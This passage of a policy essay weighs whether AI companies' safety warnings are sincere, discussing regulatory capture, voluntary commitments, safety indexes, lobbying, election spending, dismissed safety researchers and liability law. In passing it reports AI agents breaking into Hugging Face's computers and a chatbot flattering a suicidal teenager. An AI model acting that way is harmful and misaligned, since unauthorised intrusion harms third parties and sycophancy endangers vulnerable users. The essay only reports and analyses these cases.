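Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Its best-known advocates are Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days of the 2023 pause letter, they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of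 workers and "massive data theft". They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself.

A nonprofit had organized that letter, so the statement wasn't mainly an accusation against the companies. But two months later Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence warning that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi (2023)). By May 2026 Bender was accusing the companies directly. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she says they are telling people to "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit labor.

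Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, calls existential risk "a most effective sleight of hand" because it always concerns something that hasn't happened yet. He also argues that large failures usually combine several small ones, so fixing today's manageable faults may be the best protection against a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument fairly well, since it began with an ordinary failure to contain a test.

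Researchers can measure whether warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The lawsuits of 2026 also suggest that states can sue over harm to children while Congress argues about superintelligence.

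However, a company's testing budget is more limited than public concern. OpenAI's main safety framework covers only catastrophic harm, and its testers spent their one hurried week with GPT-4o looking for that kind of harm. Bender and her colleagues have good evidence on this narrower point, even if nobody at OpenAI planned the distraction.

### Rules that burden rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing".

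A fixed compliance cost weighs more on smaller companies. If a law cost every AI developer $20 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic favors usually exempt small companies or less capable models. If the law applied only above $500 million in revenue, as New York's does, the start-up would pay nothing. A challenger that had just reached $600 million would pay about 3 percent, which is a nuisance but wouldn't usually keep it out of the market.

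Sacks has a better argument against licensing, which would require developers to get permission before each release. He calls this a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licenses, and predicts long queues. A rich company can survive a six-month wait more easily than a start-up can. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food rules. That is a fair answer to people who think all regulation kills competition, but the comparison doesn't fit licensing, because restaurants don't need a federal agency to approve each new dish.

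In March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, but he said the rules would protect big companies regardless (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). This makes regulatory capture a claim about the rules' effects, so showing that Amodei means well would not refute it. Evidence of capture would have to come from the text of the rules.

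The worry extends to people who favor regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. The pattern of support also looks suspicious. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *세계 최강 AI 기업이 주장하는 AI 감속론, 진정성 의문*, observed that the leading companies were asking for rules while those behind them objected. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg had taken their concerns about a new regulator to Trump.

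But the objectors also have interests. Huang sells chips, Zuckerberg is trying to catch up, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether Sacks, who also comes from Silicon Valley investing, was being hypocritical. Dismissing arguments because of self-interest would rule out almost everyone in the dispute.

Sacks would rely on product liability. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would reduce the incentive to race, and Europe is moving that way. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Liability works for a dangerous answer about medicine, but much less well for damage that exceeds the company's entire value, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

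### Voluntary steps and stricter laws

Companies may also regulate themselves to avoid outside regulation. The day after the September statements, Berkowitz wrote that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". At the time, members of Congress were begging to stay in session to deal with AI, and Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced systems.

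Critics call a related practice safety washing, which means presenting a company as more careful than its conduct warrants. Gyges argued that treating METR as a real check on Anthropic was so implausible that it looked like "an attempt to evade oversight".

Companies in other industries have behaved this way. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that American manufacturers had cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, as one would expect if companies were trying to forestall new laws. Emissions fell even though the companies' motive was strategic. But the cuts could stop well short of what a law would have required, and the companies could reverse them when the pressure eased.

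The theory that Amodei wrote his essay to forestall legislation has an obvious problem, because he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and in November outlined a whole law. A company facing Sanders's bill might still ask for a mild law to head off a harsh one. But the theory better fits a company that praises voluntary standards and opposes every bill.

### The evidence for sincerity

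Many founders feared AI before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes a private 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worried that Musk could make himself a dictator if he controlled the company that controlled AGI.

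These statements make it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about other motives. A frightening mission can attract donors and researchers long before there is a product, and OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges on the day it launched. The 2017 email was also part of a struggle over who would run OpenAI, and both of its writers had a stake in the outcome.

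People have given up good jobs over safety. Fortune (2026) describes a series of departures: Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, followed by Coxon in September. It is hard to see resignations as marketing, but they show only what the people leaving believe. Some who left accused their employers of not taking the danger seriously enough, which supports the warnings but counts against the companies' commitment to safety.

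How much a resignation reveals also depends on what the person saw. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) distrusts Anthropic's leaders but wanted harder evidence from Coxon about what happened inside the company.

Many more have stayed and spoken up. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics promptly accused them of virtue signaling and seeking regulatory capture. But slower growth would probably reduce the value of most signatories' own shares.

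The warnings have also caused trouble for the companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Jon Decker blames Anthropic's own rhetoric and quotes an official who called the company "politically naive" for telling everyone its product might destroy the world and not expecting the government to get involved.

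This is some evidence against a purely cynical reading, but someone acting cynically can miscalculate, and Amodei protested when the controls came. The companies' statements also have mixed effects on lawsuits. Grieving families can quote OpenAI's admission about long conversations in court, but a general warning about extinction is of almost no use to them. Such a warning may protect a company that is about to sell shares, because investors can sue over serious risks it failed to disclose.

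### Why the companies don't stop

Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could destroy the economy or the human species, they should stop work and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, Newport says, they are frightening millions of people for money.

Shakeel Hashim made a more detailed version of this complaint in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, a response to an essay Amodei published in January 2026. Amodei had written that extremely powerful AI might be one or two years away, and proposed starting with laws that require companies to disclose what they are doing. Hashim pointed out that California's disclosure law passed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, and that stricter laws would then have to follow in less than a year. He also noted that Amodei fears autocracies with large data centers while accepting investment from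 such countries, and that he wants strong governance of AI companies while planning a share sale likely to weaken it. Amodei proposed much stronger legislation in November, which somewhat weakened the criticism that his policies were timid but did not answer the criticisms about money.

Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its position "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei adds that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Newport's dilemma leaves out this third option. A company that thinks AI is dangerous but expects it to be built anyway may reasonably prefer to be the one building it.

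The reply depends on the company being more careful than its rivals and staying that way. Several companies make the same argument about one another, but if four companies each stay in the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. Competition can also reduce the extra care that justified staying. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors pushed ahead.

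In September, Sacks wrote that if Amodei and Altman did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Constantin reported that in the same post Sacks told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Competition law may forbid the agreement he suggested, but he was right that each company can slow down alone without anyone's permission.

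### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. A costly signal is an action that requires enough sacrifice that a company without the professed commitment would be unlikely to take it.

A company's announcement that safety comes first is weak evidence of its commitment if uncommitted companies make the same announcement almost as often. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI companies are committed to safety, and that 90 of those and 80 of the others announce that safety comes first. Learning that a randomly chosen company made the announcement should raise confidence that it is committed from 50 percent to only about 53 percent, since 90 of the 170 companies that made it are committed.

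Suppose instead that 60 of the committed companies and 10 of the others delay a profitable product for safety reasons. Of these 70 companies, 60 are committed, or about 86 percent.

| What the company does | Committed companies (of 100) | Uncommitted companies (of 100) | Confidence that it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Stays silent | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Takes the costly step | 60 | 10 | 86% |
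| Does not take it | 40 | 90 | 31% |

A company gains little by speaking but looks noticeably worse if it stays silent, so nearly every company speaks. It would take about 15 statements to change an observer's view as much as one act that requires a sacrifice, and that assumes each statement is independent evidence, which 15 speeches by the same executive are not.

The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial confidence. Someone who is only 10 percent confident that the company is committed should become 40 percent confident after the costly act, while someone who starts at 90 percent should reach 98. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, yet they still disagree about whether the company is probably committed. Karpf saw a similar pattern in responses to Amodei's September essay, which he thought nobody could read neutrally. Readers who already trusted Amodei saw responsible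 leadership, and the others saw a huckster.

People also disagree about how much a company gives up by a given act. In 2026 Anthropic announced a powerful model called Mythos but did not release it to the public at the time, citing the risk. The podcaster Rob Wiblin considered this a serious sacrifice because he thought the model could raise the company's yearly revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that he never considered another explanation, which is that the model wasn't ready and Anthropic announced it to build excitement before a share sale. If 40 of the 100 uncommitted companies would have done the same for the publicity, the act raises confidence that a company is committed only from 50 to 60 percent.

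### Mixed motives

The calculation oversimplifies by sorting companies into two kinds, since a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. When Amodei published his January essay, Quartz remarked that the argument might be sincere but the timing was "marketing-grade". Axios pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's support for regulation may help it recruit researchers who care about safety. That benefit doesn't make the support insincere, though it does make the support easier to sustain.

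Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that the belief "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, he cites the share sale Anthropic was preparing, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf therefore thinks that sincerity doesn't settle who should be in charge. A well-meaning executive will tend to be most convinced by the safety measures his company can accept.

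Karpf applies this to embedded evaluators. An evaluator at Anthropic lacks a bank supervisor's legal backing and works beside people who earn far more. He expects that she will eventually apply for a job there if she is paid a fifth of what they get for similar work. If the company's own backers match the salary, she depends on them. He compares her position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

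Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to be trusted to regulate itself. Ten months earlier, Amodei had said on *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves (Fortune, 2026). In his September essay, he asked governments to impose binding rules on his competitors. Karpf's more careful point still holds. Amodei wants the law to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, so complying would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its rivals.

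Motives also differ within a company. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence while colleagues were preparing the share sale, and neither group's beliefs can simply be treated as the company's. A company's actions depend on which group prevails in a given decision, as when OpenAI chose version HH despite the doubts of its Model Behavior team.

Companies also change. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, rushed the testing of GPT-4o in 2024 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Anyone who judged its sincerity by either of the first two episodes would have predicted the next one badly.

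### Five tests

A more useful question is how likely an uncommitted company would have been to do the same thing. Five kinds of evidence help answer it.

An act is stronger evidence of a company's commitment if it was expensive and the company had a choice. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The pause was expensive, but a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers would have to tighten its security anyway. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it would have been in June, before the break-in.

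Timing can help establish motive if it shows whether a company acted before or after it came under pressure. A safeguard introduced before a journalist asks about the problem, or before a bill is moving through Congress, is harder to explain as public relations. Coincidences with product news are much less informative. Quartz noted that Anthropic updated Claude on the day of Amodei's January essay, but if a company announces something on half of all working days, about half of its essays will coincide with an announcement by chance.

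A company that isn't committed to careful testing can easily promise it, but it risks being shown to have broken that promise if it lets outsiders see and publish the results. The size of the risk depends on who chooses the evaluators, what the company may redact and whether it can end the arrangement. Sacks, who disagrees with Karpf on most things, also doubts METR's independence.

A company's lobbying should match its public statements. A company that warns of catastrophe in public but privately asks legislators to weaken a safety bill has shown that it values its own interests above safety. Support for a bill is harder to interpret, since a sincere company and one seeking regulatory capture might both back it. The specific provisions a company supports can help distinguish the two. If it backs a duty that would cost it more than its rivals, or an exemption for its smaller competitors,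 it gives up an advantage that a purely self-interested company would want to keep.

How a company treats internal critics matters because they often know of problems before outsiders do. A company that wants to find its faults has reason to protect people who report them, while one that mainly wants to look safe has reason to keep those people quiet. If Hubinger keeps his influence after his public reply to Coxon, that will count in Anthropic's favor. Dismissals are harder to judge, because an employee who raises a safety concern may also have broken a legitimate rule about confidential information. The best comparison is with how the company treats people who break the same rule to say something flattering about it.

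## What the companies' conduct shows

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies signed later. No company faced a penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 (83 percent) and Apple scored four (13 percent). The average was 53 percent.

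Companies did well on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. They averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven scored zero. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, and a team without power can't delay a launch. But Google earned the point by building safety assessments into its pre-launch reviews, and the advice against releasing Bard reportedly disappeared from one of those reviews.

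The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although in early 2024 its safety staff were objecting to romantic chatbots for minors. A company may also keep a promise, especially one about security, without publishing anything about it. The wording of the promises also left a lot to interpretation. The two scorers at first agreed on 76 percent of the answers, while random guessing would have produced agreement on about half.

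High scores do not show that signing the commitments changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, a commitment that is easier to check. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed but had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

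### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that organized the 2023 pause letter. For its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, current harms and governance. The grades follow the American school scale, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
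|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0.65 (F) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 0.33 (F) |

The two rankings are similar, partly because both rely heavily on what companies publish. xAI's F for current harms had less to do with disclosure, since the reviewers cited sexualized images generated by Grok. The overall grades also hide large differences between areas. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI, the other leader, also got a D+ for existential safety, and no company did better.

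The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and it gives companies credit for endorsing its statement on the subject and for answering its survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic and xAI. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a campaign group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret. It acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and can't always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

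The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the September calls to slow down, so the grades don't show whether companies behaved better afterwards.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that this voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

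OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, stated that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". ("Post-mitigation" means after the company has added safeguards.) The April 2025 version added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasoned that such a release could change the overall level of risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to give it. The company promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival.

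When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced its binding commitments with "recommendations for industry-wide safety", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It now commits only to considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that the company needed flexibility under competitive pressure, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026).

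Both changes are defensible, since a company that stopped on its own would leave the most advanced AI development to less careful companies. If a company no longer intends to keep a promise, it is also better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly.

But if four companies each promise to keep a safeguard for as long as every serious competitor does, one release by a fifth company that never had the safeguard frees all four from their promises. xAI may already be that fifth company, since the index's reviewers found that nobody at xAI has defined authority to enforce its safety thresholds. In the race game, early release would then again be each company's best choice.

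The timing also counts against Anthropic, which dropped its unconditional promise to pause just as the promise was becoming likely to bind. Such a promise matters only once models become dangerous, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay written after the revision, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that "now the risks are clearly here".

Around the same time, though, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over a different principle. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Voss reports that the government then blacklisted the company and that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. A second case is pending. The index's reviewers still criticized Anthropic's other military work, but no law had required the refusal, and it was clearly expensive.

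OpenAI has also been both less cautious and more cautious than its framework. In 2024 it rushed tests that the framework required. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it could have tried to invoke the framework's clause about competitors. A framework therefore doesn't reliably predict what a company will do, though its wording still determines what outsiders can hold the company to.

### Public support for regulation and private lobbying

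In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which carries the strictest duties. The two positions are compatible, since a general-purpose system can be much less powerful than the models Altman wanted licensed. By 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, which is harder to reconcile with his 2023 request.

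The European law's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would drive talent out of California and that safety rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked legislators to remove penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred, and got much of what it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the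 bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill outright. Newsom vetoed it.

A company's position on a bill is a poor guide to its products. Musk backed the strictest American proposal of the time, but xAI later got some of the worst grades in the index. Consistency between a company's words and its lobbying doesn't guarantee good grades either. Mistral came last, even though its lobbying against strict rules for models like its own matches its chief executive's dismissal of talk of extinction as a distraction.

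Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires companies to disclose their safety practices but does not make them liable for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies that followed the European code or a federal agreement as already complying with state rules. Granting that request would have spared companies duplicate paperwork, but it could also have left California with little to enforce.

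Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Karpf objects that Anthropic wants the law to require what it already does. That objection fits the disclosure rules well but the Illinois law less well, because the Illinois law requires yearly independent audits, and the index's reviewers found that Anthropic had none for its safety evaluations.

Amodei now asks for more, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block a release. He would limit that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. Such a law would not have applied to a chatbot that flatters a suicidal teenager, though it might have stopped a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

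### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also put money into the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry's side, launched in August 2025. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found it. Its donors, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, provided more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

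Leading the Future promised to support candidates who wanted a "national regulatory framework". NOTUS calls this a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws, which Congress had twice refused to do in 2025. A single national rule would help companies that otherwise have to follow fifty different state rules. But Hashim and Irwin report that the group backed overriding the state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which would have left fewer rules overall.

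Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counts another $30 million from sources the group has not named. Meta set up its own groups, and the same tracker found that two of them held $65 million but were dormant, while Meta had spent only $1.9 million.

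By late June the groups favoring regulation had spent nearly $28 million and those opposing it $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the money went into the Democratic primary in a New York congressional district where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, puts the two main networks' spending on his race at $21.3 million, of which Leading the Future, which opposed him, spent $8.2 million. On these figures Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

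According to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries. But a group can reach a high success rate by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) looked at competitive races in November and found that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups had gone to losers. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

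The spending is better evidence of the donors' aims than of their influence. Anthropic's money supported the kind of law its executives asked for in public. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because Brockman gave his own money, not the company's. He paid for a campaign against state rules, but by the end of November he was proposing limits on AI with Altman. He withdrew a $25 million donation when OpenAI's staff objected, so employees can change how an executive spends his own money if enough of them object.

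### What happens to critics inside the companies

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

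Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published corporate documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the terms were in place for years. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Terms like these distort the public record. If 20 of 100 departing employees have serious safety concerns and the agreement silences 18 of them, outsiders hear from only two and may conclude that almost everyone left satisfied. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had put similar clauses in a small number of severance agreements and said it would not enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta was still enforcing such an agreement in 2026. The institute also reported in its index that only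 Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies, and that OpenAI's record fell short of its policy.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

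The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be largely accurate. A researcher who works with an evaluator may share more than the company has approved, and a company has good reasons to protect the details of an unreleased model. Dismissal is a severe response if the disclosure went to an evaluator the company itself works with, but whether it was too severe depends on what they shared. OpenAI signed a formal agreement with METR about a month later, which makes it less likely that the company simply wanted to keep METR out, though it may still have wanted to control what METR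 learned. Without the messages and the rules they allegedly broke, outsiders can't tell which side is right. The fear the three describe could be harmful either way, because employees will act on what they believe happened to their colleagues.

California's SB 53 forbids companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so someone who takes a concern to METR may have less protection than someone who takes it to the government.

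### What the new laws change

A law can make a company's motives matter less by imposing the same penalty for an act no matter who commits it. The existing and proposed measures do this in very different ways.

| Measure | Cost it adds to an early release | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The safety report must be ready on release day; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Companies write their own safety rules |
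| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state must hear of serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The fines are small for large companies |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor checks the company every year | A yearly audit may come long after a release |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Legal costs, and possibly an order governing later products | Investigations are slow |
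| Strict liability, proposed | The company pays for the harm even if it was careful | It can't pay more than it has |
| Federal licensing, proposed | No sales until the government approves the model | Safe products wait too |

The fines alone would not stop a determined company. For a company just above the RAISE Act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 17 hours of revenue. For one with $20 billion, it is 26 minutes. If releasing a month early brings in an extra $100 million, a company that cares only about money will pay the fine.

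Disclosure laws have more effect through what they make public. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report and published one 42 days later, which broke no law. Under SB 53, the same delay could bring a fine, and a prosecutor could also act if the report was materially false.

But SB 53 does not set a minimum safety standard. A company has to follow the framework it publishes, and it may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. Such a law may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are harder to violate. Anthropic revised its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though there is no public evidence that the law was the reason.

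The Federal Trade Commission can punish deception without any special law on AI. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The subpoenas do not mean that the agency has found a violation.

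The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Its stronger tool is the order that follows, which can bind a company for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order after the privacy complaints of 2011, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty was large, but it came eight years after the complaints, long after Facebook had gained its users.

The White House has also moved toward compelling AI companies to act. After Anthropic's October report on its agents, the White House ordered the leading companies to disclose any similar incidents and help the organizations affected. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate. The administration has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

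*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. This would largely remove the advantage of skipping tests, since a company that hurried would still have to wait for approval, and its application would be weaker. The act would also give officials great power over a few companies. The administration had already tried to punish one of them over the Pentagon contract, so Amodei's request for protection against political favoritism addresses a real risk.

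### Strict liability and its limits

Kahn compares strict liability to the rule for tiger owners, who are responsible for anyone the animal hurts, however good the cage was. The more damage an early release did, the more the AI company would pay, so it would have a reason to look for faults that nobody else had thought of. Regulators would not have to specify the right tests in advance. In the race game, waiting becomes the better choice once companies bear more than half of the harm, and strict liability could raise their share above that level.

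Victims would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is often the hardest part of the suicide cases. Kahn also warns that the rule could limit open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may copy and modify. A developer who gives a model away earns nothing from a stranger's use of it and can't monitor that use, but might have to pay for any harm that results. He adds that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. If a developer is liable for what a hospital does with its model, it may prefer to sell the medical service itself.

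Liability does the least to deter the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $300 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the company's expected loss by only $50 million, so a company following its financial interest would leave it out.

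*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests requiring insurance to close this gap. If the company in the example had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium before the release would be about $1 billion, or $500 million with the safeguard in place, so the safeguard would pay for itself. An insurer liable for that much would also have reason to inspect the company, fund safety research and refuse to cover a reckless launch.

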